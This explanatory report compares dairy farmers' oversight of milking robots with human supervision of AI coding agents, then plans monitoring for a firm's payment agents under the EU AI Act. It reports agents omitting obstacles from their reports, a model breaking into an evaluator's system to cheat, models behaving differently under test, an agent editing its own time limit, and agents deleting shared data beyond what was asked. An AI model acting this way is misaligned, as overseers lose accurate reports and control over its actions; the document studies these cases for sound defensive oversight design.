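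A high approval rate does not prove that a user is inattentive. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly careful user will approve 99.9% of commands. A permission request also differs from a mastitis alert because the software sends one for every command of a certain type, whether or not anything looks wrong. A milking robot that worked this way would ask the farmer for permission before attaching each cup.

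To measure attention directly, Anthropic commissioned a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester answered. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. The researchers also gave the same commands to an automated check, an AI model that reviews each action before it runs. The published totals imply this breakdown:

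| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' judgement to the automated check would have stopped only six more commands. Testers refused 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 13.6% of all commands, so people and software tended to overlook the same ones. This is discouraging if human reviewers are meant to catch what software misses.

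Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is better evidence of alarm fatigue than the Kentucky farms provided, because the researchers knew which commands should be refused. But the testers who got through 50 requests may have been quick to approve commands from the start. They also worked in a test environment, where they would have lost nothing if a file was deleted, while a farmer bears the loss from a missed cow. Programmers are probably more careful with their own projects, but they would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands to match the check.

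Users do look closely at some requests. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single commands. A plan describes the whole job before it starts, so a minute spent reading it is more useful than a minute spent reading one command. Dairy farmers similarly checked few alerts but chose them well. However, the cases the farmers missed were probably mostly mild, while the testers approved plainly dangerous commands.

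Some users turn off an AI agent's permission checks, much as some farmers switch off minor alarms. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

### From approving to interrupting

A February 2026 study by Anthropic compared new users of Claude Code with experienced ones. Blockchain News reports that new users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%.

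These two changes fit together, because users who stop approving each step can no longer refuse a bad one and can only interrupt. The Decoder plays down the second change, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The interruption rate nearly doubled, but over 90% of turns still passed without an interruption.

Farmers make a similar change when they stop attending every milking and go to see the cows that are overdue. They can find those cows from a list, but a programmer has to be watching at the right time and recognise that something is going wrong. The figures do not measure how often the interruptions were justified.

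Experience may also explain less of the change than it seems to. People who disliked the agent had probably stopped using it long before their 750th session. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, adds that manual approval was the default, so some users may simply have been adjusting the product to their preferences.

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. New users on those plans may never spend weeks reading each command before it runs, just as a farmer who starts out with milking robots may never have milked in a parlour.

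### Learning with an AI's help

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people learn less when an AI helps them. Fifty-two programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI chat assistant that was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. Either way, the gap is large, at 0.74 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), and chance alone would produce such a gap about 1% of the time. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

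The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors, the skill a supervisor needs most. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. Gallacher learned to repair his robot in much the same way.

The results varied greatly with how people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average score | Average time |
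|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find or check errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

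People who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI. But the groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been better learners anyway. The experiment used a chat assistant instead of an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because users have to think less about what to ask. Tamkin works for Anthropic and Shen did the research on a fellowship there, though the result doesn't serve the company's commercial interest.

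Other trials have found conflicting average effects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. Access to an assistant raised their later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. In trials with a total of 1,222 people, unaided scores fell by about 0.42 standard deviations.

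But these studies agree that the harm falls mainly on people who have the AI do the work for them. In the large trials, it was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, people who had the assistant write their text lost their gains once they no longer had it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds a shift in how newer learners practise that is consistent with AI use, but it can't show that AI caused the shift.

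These results concern people acquiring a new skill, so they are most relevant to the farmers and staff who never milked in a parlour. They suggest that a beginner can learn while a machine does the work, but only if they make an effort the work no longer requires.

### Do experienced people lose a skill they already have?

The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software. The study looked only at examinations done without the software.

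Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 examinations in the three months after. After adjustment for other factors, the odds ratio was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The researchers told The Hospitalist that all the doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the drop was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates.

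Nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so the season, or a change in which patients the doctors examined without AI, may have affected the results. One of several letters to the journal about the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), called the change "skill reallocation". If software reliably spots growths, doctors may get less practice at spotting them and concentrate on getting a complete view of the bowel. The letter argues that this is dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is off or wrong.

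In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cited research in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they had AI, and inferred that the doctors were waiting for the software's marks instead of searching for themselves. This is very close to Treichler's warning about farmers who wait for alarms. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant only to generate hypotheses. They added that if AI does weaken unaided performance, trials comparing doctors with and without AI may exaggerate its benefit.

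A larger Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before (95% range) |
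|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

For the experienced doctors, the range excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. But it still includes a fall in their detection rate from 28% to about 23%, so the trial can't rule out a serious loss.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using the AI. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the software, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. Mori worked on both studies, so rivalry between research groups probably doesn't explain the difference.

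A farmer with a milking robot is more like the Polish doctors, because the robot keeps running while the farmer inspects a few cows. So the Norwegian result is only mildly reassuring about the stockperson's eye. Colonoscopy is also closer to robotic milking than to an AI agent's work, because the software looks for one kind of abnormality and the doctor still examines every patient.

### Errors that nobody can list in advance

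A milking robot does one job and mostly fails in familiar ways. It misses a teat, a cup falls off, or a sensor drifts. Some problems do surprise farmers, such as the ransomware attack in Switzerland, but a manufacturer could list most of the faults in a repair guide.

Anthropic sorts the dangerous actions of agents by cause. An agent may go beyond what the user wanted, misjudge how much its action will affect, follow hostile instructions hidden in a web page or file, or pursue a goal of its own. The company says it does not currently see the last of these in practice. Each cause can lead to countless different errors. In one case the company recorded, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of a program. The agent started deleting the shared copies on a server, when the user may have meant only those on their own computer.

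In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh explain why such errors are hard to foresee. They distinguish delegating an action from delegating discretion, the judgement about how to carry it out. A milking robot decides whether a cow is due for milking by applying limits that the farmer can look up, whereas the agent had to decide what "clean up" meant.

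Whether that deletion was an error depends on what the user wanted, which no sensor can measure. A cow's conductivity reading, by contrast, means the same thing whatever the farmer wants. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its automated check had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

Agents also change faster than milking robots. In July 2026 an outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested how well Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents resist hidden instructions. When Anthropic published the results on August 7, it added that OpenAI had since released a new version, which could change the results. The Bavarian field test can serve as a rough guide to milking robots for much longer.

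### What it costs to find out

If each check takes five minutes, which is a guess, 300 checks of unflagged cows take 25 hours. If checking one of an agent's tasks takes an hour, 300 checks take 300 hours, or more than seven working weeks. Some tasks are much quicker to check, such as writing a program that sorts a list. Others may take an expert as long to check as to do.

Passi and Singh observed researchers testing agents in a computational biology laboratory. Agents sometimes appeared to complete a task, but closer review showed that they had taken a shortcut or misaligned the data. Other researchers have to be able to trust the method behind a scientific result, so the reviewer needs to examine the steps too, even when the result looks correct.

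An AI agent's past work is usually easier to check than a milking robot's. Agents usually leave a record of the commands they ran, so a reviewer can reconstruct last month's work, though reading a long record takes time and skill. A farmer has to catch a cow to examine her udder, and can't go back to examine it as it was a month ago.

### When the machine writes its own report

A milking robot's sensors can be wrong, but it does not write an account of its work, as AI agents often do. Busy users may read little beyond that account. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. A comparable failure in a milking robot would be recording a normal visit after leaving a cow unmilked. Extra instructions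 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the models' omissions.

Some agents also cheat by getting a task to count as done without doing it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a cybersecurity test that was impossible to solve because of a set-up mistake. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing system. This set off a security alert but did no damage. The institute treats its counts of cheating as minimums because the software that looks for cheating may miss some cases. Farm records of mastitis may also miss cases.

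Good test results may also overstate how well an agent behaves in ordinary use, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently. A robot milks the same way whether or not a researcher is standing beside it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. More generally, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening.

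### The case against relying on the user

Companies and governments often promise to keep AI systems safe with a "human in the loop" who can approve or stop what the systems do. Passi and Singh call this a shallow picture of oversight. They argue that a supervisor needs to know what the agent can do, see what it is doing, have real control over it and be able to intervene in time. Without the first three, they say, a pause button is of little use, because the supervisor can't tell when to press it.

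They also warn that users may take the blame for failures that others caused, and that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee because people become complacent. They still consider human oversight necessary, but want the companies that build and deploy agents to share the work instead of leaving it to each user.

The dairy evidence partly supports them. Farmers own the herd, know their cows and can change the settings, yet they left most alerts unchecked, often because they lacked time. An employee who supervises an agent may have less authority than a farmer and no more time. Farmers also bear the losses from their mistakes, while an agent's mistakes may harm customers or strangers who had no say.

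Farmers were useful in ways that the alert list did not capture, such as noticing sick cows while fetching others. People may contribute more when they can look at the work itself than when they have to answer a stream of requests. The high rejection rate for plans fits this view, though nobody has shown that the rejected plans were the bad ones.

### What agents can do that robots can't

A farmer can't ask a robot why it flagged a cow, but a user can ask an agent to explain its plan before it starts. Agents can also review each other's work, and UK AISI says it is typical to have one monitor another. It is unclear how much this improves detection.

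Anthropic's automated check works in two stages. A quick filter, set to be cautious, gives each action only a yes or no. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same information and reasons about it before deciding. The company measured false alerts on 10,000 real actions by its own staff's agents, and missed detections on 52 real actions that had gone too far.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
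|---|---|---|
| Quick filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second look removes about 95% of the false alerts, but also about 11% of the true ones. On the Dutch research farm, Steeneveld and colleagues' network removed 35% of the false alerts and 10% of the true ones. The data are very different, but the second look clearly helped the software far more than a cow's history helped the network.

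With a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 99.6%, the check would meet the milking-robot target of 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity. This result is uncertain, because with only 52 dangerous actions the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Most of the two-stage system's alerts may still be false. If ten of every 10,000 actions were dangerous, which is only an assumption, the quick filter alone would stop about nine of them and 850 harmless ones, so about 1% of its alerts would be correct. Both stages together would stop about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, so about 17% of alerts would be correct.

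A false alert is less disruptive with an AI agent than with a milking robot. A farmer has to walk to the barn to check it, while an agent blocked by one usually tries another way without involving anyone. Developers can therefore accept more false alerts than farmers would.

The agent's explanations are less useful for checking its actions. Anthropic excludes the agent's own messages from the check so that the agent's arguments can't lead to a wrong decision. The check did worse on dangerous actions when the company included those messages and the results of the agent's commands. A plan can still help a user spot a misunderstanding before work starts, but it is weak evidence of what the agent went on to do.

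The automated check also seems to help in real use. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, users chose their own mode, and an AI model did the grading. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

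### Which dairy findings carry over

| Finding from robotic milking | Verdict for AI agents | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| When failures are rare, most alerts are false, even from an accurate detector | Transfers | The arithmetic is the same for any machine |
| People closely check only a small share of what the machine sends them | Transfers | Testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands |
| They choose well what to check | Transfers weakly | Users question plans, but testers overlooked plain dangers |
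| Being on call is a burden, even when alarms are few | Transfers weakly | Most of an agent's work can wait |
| People should judge a machine separately for each task | Transfers weakly | An agent has no fixed list of tasks, and each new version may behave differently |
| Random checks of unflagged cases show what the machine misses | Transfers weakly | The statistics hold, but a check can be slow and uncertain |
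| Supervising gives too little practice in the old skill | Transfers weakly | Beginners who delegate learn less, but studies of experienced people conflict |
| Failure counts are too low when they depend on the system that detects failures | Transfers | Software that looks for cheating also misses cases |
| The machine's own records are reliable unless a part is faulty | Fails | Agents may leave out obstacles or cheat |
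| One cheap outside measure, such as the cell count, shows whether supervision works | Fails | An agent's many kinds of task have no common measure of quality |

None of these studies measured the stress or sleep of people who supervise agents, so the conclusion about being on call is an inference. An agent that stops usually just leaves its task unfinished until somebody returns, whereas a stopped milking robot keeps cows waiting. Claude Code's automated check hands decisions back to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and if no user is there to ask, the agent shuts down. An agent that runs an online shop at night would be more like a milking robot, because customers would be waiting.

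Agents can also do serious damage while they are running. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 computing units and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran. A phone alert answered ten minutes later would probably have come too late.

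## Planning the supervision of AI agents, with a worked example

Suppose a firm's AI agents pay suppliers and update customer records. They take 2,000 consequential actions a day, 250 days a year, and 0.2% of these are seriously wrong, such as a payment to the wrong company. That makes four serious errors a day, or 1,000 a year. An automated monitor checks every action and raises an alert when one looks wrong.

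These figures are assumptions, and a real firm would not know its error rate at the start. It would have to decide how urgently to treat each kind of event, how many alerts its staff can handle, how to find what the monitor misses, who may stop the agents, how to keep people in practice, and what to do when the model changes.

### Sort events by urgency

The urgency of an event depends on whether the firm can undo the action and how fast the harm grows in the meantime.

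| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Nobody can undo the action, and a short delay does little harm | A large payment to an account the firm has never paid before |
| Call someone now | Harm is growing, or the agents have stopped and customers are waiting | The same invoice paid again and again |
| Review today | Staff can still put it right tomorrow | An odd change to a customer's address |
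| Count only | The event does no harm by itself | A failed login that worked on the second try |

Dairy farmers make the same distinction between abnormal milk, which must never reach the tank, and a mildly ill cow, who can wait until the next day. Events that the firm only counts still matter in large numbers, as a milking robot's retries do.

A block works only if the agent can't get around it. Passi and Singh describe tests of "The AI Scientist", a research agent that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When experiments ran over their time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The firm should therefore set its limits in the payment system, where the agents don't have permission to change them. That system should also add up payments to the same account, in case an agent splits a large payment into small ones.

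### Set an alert budget

An alert budget is the number of alerts that staff have time to check properly. If one person has two hours a day and each alert takes five minutes (a guess), the budget is 24 alerts a day. The table shows what a monitor with a sensitivity of 80% would produce at two levels of specificity.

| | 99% specificity | 95% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts a day | 3.2 | 3.2 |
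| False alerts a day | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 23 | 103 |
| Success rate | 14% | 3% |
| Time to check them all | 1.9 hours | 8.6 hours |
| Alerts per ten minutes of an eight-hour day | 0.5 | 2.1 |

Only the first setting fits the budget. The number of alerts hardly depends on the assumed error rate, because most alerts are false. If only 0.02% of actions were wrong, the stricter monitor would still raise about 20 alerts a day, but fewer than 2% of them would be real.

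Control-room operators in chemical plants and power stations also have to keep up with alarms. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre, collects limits from the standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 and from EEMUA 191, a guide by an association of industrial equipment users. The target is about one alarm per operator every ten minutes, because an operator needs about that long to assess a problem, act, and see the plant recover. About two alarms in ten minutes is "sub-optimal" and more than two is "poor". By this measure, 23 alerts in a working day are well within the target, while 103 are just inside the "poor" range.

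Emerson, a supplier of control systems, says in its article *Alarm management by numbers* that these limits come largely from the practical experience of companies on the committees. Many plants have not met them. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares the recommended 144 alarms a day with averages of 900 to 2,000 in different industries. The IChemE Safety Centre tells other industries to adjust the limits to their own conditions. A firm that wants to use them should start from the fourth edition of EEMUA's guide, *Alarm Systems* (2024).

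The dairy evidence suggests a much lower limit for people with other work to do. Farmers in the Dutch and Kentucky studies received 12 to 16 alerts a day, about a tenth of the control-room target, and left most unchecked. The Kentucky farmers responded more often on days with 20 alerts or fewer. Even 23 a day may therefore be too many for an accountant with other tasks, especially when six out of seven are false.

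The firm could pay for more reviewers and use a looser setting. Suppose that lowering the specificity to 95% raised the sensitivity from 80% to 95%. The monitor would catch 0.6 more errors a day, or three a week, but raise 80 more alerts a day. Catching each extra error would take about 11 hours of checking. That could be worthwhile if a typical error costs thousands of euros, but only if reviewers stay careful through a hundred alerts a day. The evidence from farms and from Anthropic's testers gives little reason to expect that they would.

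A second automated check of the alerts is probably a better use of resources. In Anthropic's tests, it removed about 95% of false alerts but also 11% of true ones. If it did as well here, the looser setting would leave about five false alerts and 3.4 true ones a day. The firm would have to test this on its own data, because Anthropic measured it on programming work.

Some alerts will recur for the same supplier or customer. Reviewers shouldn't ignore them, because some repeated alerts in the Dutch study were clinical cases. Control rooms have a safer method called shelving, in which the operator silences an alarm for a limited time and the system then restores it. The firm could let reviewers shelve an alert for a week, but not permanently.

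### Check what the monitor lets through

The monitor in this example misses 0.8 errors a day, or 200 a year. They are hard to find because only about one unflagged action in 2,500 is seriously wrong, whereas just over one in a hundred unflagged cows in Bavaria had clinical mastitis. Checking ten random unflagged actions a day would take 50 minutes and find about one error a year. In more than a third of years the checks would find none, even if the monitor was working as expected. By the sample-size rule, the firm would need about 7,500 checks without an error to show that no more than one unflagged action in 2,500 is seriously wrong.

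So the firm should aim most of its checks at the actions that could do the most damage. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 daily actions are large payments or payments to new accounts, and half of the missed errors are among them. Checking ten of these a day would find an error about every five weeks. A few checks should still go to ordinary actions, because the firm may be wrong about where the errors are. It should calculate the error rate separately for each group, since the risky actions would otherwise make the monitor look worse than it is.

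Planted errors can test the reviewers. Each day, the software adds one known error to the alert list and cancels it whatever the reviewer decides, so no money leaves the firm. If reviewers catch 30 out of 30, the firm can be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of errors like these. Their catch rate matters because the monitor flags only 80% of real errors, and the firm stops only the flagged errors that reviewers recognise. If they recognise 80% of those, the firm stops 64% of all errors, but if they do no better than Anthropic's testers, it stops about 11%.

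The firm also needs a measure of the outcome that comes from neither the agents nor the monitor, like the laboratory cell count for a milking robot. Once a month, someone outside the team could ask randomly chosen suppliers for statements of account and compare them with the firm's books and the bank's records. Counting complaints is not enough, because a supplier who has been paid twice may not complain. For customer records, the firm could ask a random group of customers whether their details are right. These checks are feasible because the agents do only two kinds of work, whereas a firm whose agents do twenty kinds would need many such measures.

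### Give someone the authority to stop the agents

At 2,000 actions in an eight-hour day, the agents take about 40 every ten minutes. Software should therefore stop them in an emergency and then call a person to investigate and decide when to restart them. One suitable trigger is the control-room definition of an alarm flood, more than ten alarms in ten minutes. This firm normally gets about one alert every 20 minutes, so the alerts in a flood would almost certainly share a cause, such as a supplier file in a new format.

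The IChemE Safety Centre suggests that about 5% of alarms should have the highest priority. For this firm, that would be roughly one call a day. If the agents worked around the clock and the calls came evenly, about two a week would come between ten at night and six in the morning. NSW DPI's target for a milking robot is fewer than two stop alarms in the whole week. But unlike a dairy farmer, the firm can easily pause its agents at night. Suppliers can usually wait until morning to be paid. If some work can't wait, the firm needs a night rota.

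IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisation chart does not prove oversight. A firm needs a named reviewer, a trigger for stepping in, clear authority to decide, a way to pass problems on, and a record of what happened. The person on call should be able to stop the agents without asking a manager, and should know that nobody will blame them for an unnecessary stop. Written instructions alone may not be enough, since many Finnish farmers still worried about their relief workers after giving them some. Everyone on the rota should therefore have practised stopping and restarting the agents.

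Stopping an agent can do damage. If the agent has sent a payment but not yet recorded it, it may send the payment again after a restart. Giving each payment a unique number lets the payment system refuse a duplicate. Agents are safely stopped when they have finished or cancelled the action in progress, cannot start a new one, and have left the queue and the log intact.

### Keep people able to do the work

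If each action takes a person five minutes, 2,000 of them take 167 hours, or a full day's work for 21 people, so the firm can't just go back to working by hand when the agents are down. Two trained people could handle about 190 actions a day, less than a tenth of the total, so the firm should decide in advance which to do first. It could start with payments due that day and records that customers are waiting for.

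For practice, each reviewer could do ten actions a week themselves, working from the original invoice or request before seeing what the agent did. This takes 50 minutes a week. Every disagreement is worth investigating, because either the agent or the reviewer has made an error. New employees should do more than ten, since people who let an AI do the work tend to learn less.

Twice a year, the firm should stop the agents for half a day, work through the priority list by hand, and restore its records from a backup. The drill would show which recent records the firm could lose, just as the Swiss farmer hit by ransomware lost his latest insemination dates.

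The case for manual practice is weaker than the case for checking unflagged actions. Nobody has measured whether farmers lose the stockperson's eye, and colonoscopy studies of experienced doctors have had conflicting results. But practice takes little time, and if a firm finds out in an emergency that nobody can do the work, it has no time to retrain anyone.

### Review the settings after every model update

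A farmer should start a new count of missed cases after a software update, and the firm should do the same when its agents or monitor get a new model. If the agents and monitor run on the same model, the firm should update them one at a time where it can, because otherwise it won't know which of them caused a change in the number of alerts.

Before the switch, the firm can run last month's actions through the new monitor to see which alerts it would have raised. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends a similar exercise before changing a plant's alarms. A month of 22 working days gives the firm about 70 errors that the old monitor caught. Testing on these alone would be biased because they exclude the errors the old monitor missed, so the firm should add errors from audits, suppliers' statements and earlier planted cases. The firm can also give the new agent the same invoices without the power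 to pay them.

Some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so good results on old cases are not enough. For the first few weeks after an update, the firm should lower the payment limits and double the number of checks. The law firm DLA Piper advises companies to record every human override and to use patterns in the overrides to improve monitoring and training. A sudden change in these patterns after an update would be a good reason to return to the old model.

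### How to recognise that a step is failing

| Step | Signs of failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting by urgency | Most calls could have waited, or customers report serious errors first | Dairy evidence for separate responses; inference for blocking agents |
| Alert budget | People close alerts in seconds, or the list grows from day to day | Dairy evidence and control-room practice |
| Checking unflagged actions | Audits never find anything, or complaints rise while recorded errors fall | Dairy evidence for random checks and an outside measure; inference for planted errors |
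| Authority to stop | One person takes every call, or staff ask permission before stopping the agents | Dairy evidence for the burden of being on call; inference for the safe state |
| Manual practice | Nobody can do the task by hand, or only one person can | Mostly inference |
| Review after updates | The measured error rates are older than the current model | Mostly inference |

Some of these signs are ambiguous. A reviewer who closes an alert in seconds may have recognised a harmless supplier, just as farmers who checked few cows chose well which ones to check. The speed is a problem if the reviewer also misses planted errors. Similarly, random audits are quite likely to find nothing in a year even with a good monitor, but an auditor who also misses planted errors isn't really checking.

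### Does the plan satisfy the EU AI Act?

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. This firm's agents are probably not high-risk, because paying suppliers is not among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The list covers certain uses in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and essential services, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe it as exhaustive.

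That would change if the agents also assessed whether customers were creditworthy. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, lists credit scoring of people for loans as high-risk. Under the draft guidelines, which are not binding, having a person approve each score would not be enough to take the system out of that category. Dividing the work among several agents would not be either, because the Commission would assess them as a single system. A firm that uses a general-purpose agent for a high-risk purpose may take on the duties of a provider, the company that supplies the system.

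The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. One reason was the delay in writing technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one standard as published, on quality management. Systems on the market before the rules apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, and a new underlying model could well count as such a change. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

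The postponement did not change the wording of Article 14. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things that overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| Overseers must be able to | Where the plan covers it | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice anomalies | Checks of unflagged actions; review after updates | Training before someone starts reviewing |
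| Stay aware that people over-rely on automated output | Planted errors, which measure this | Nothing obvious |
| Interpret the output correctly | Manual practice | Access to the original invoice or request for every alert |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Blocks and daily reviews | A way to recover completed payments |
| Stop the system "in a safe state" | On-call rota and drills | Nothing obvious |

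Article 14 sets no maximum number of alerts per person and no minimum detection rate, just as the EU's milk rules set no minimum accuracy for sensors. A firm with one reviewer and 103 alerts a day could point to a trained person and a stop button, but it would struggle to show that the oversight was effective. The alert budget and the planted errors would give it numbers to use as evidence.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the firm's own duties for a high-risk system. The firm would have to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, suspend the system if it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Keeping them for a year would suit this plan better, because audits find so few errors that the firm needs a long record to learn from them.

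Firms that use AI at work must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whether or not the system is high-risk. Since July 2026, the law has stated that they need not guarantee any particular level of literacy.
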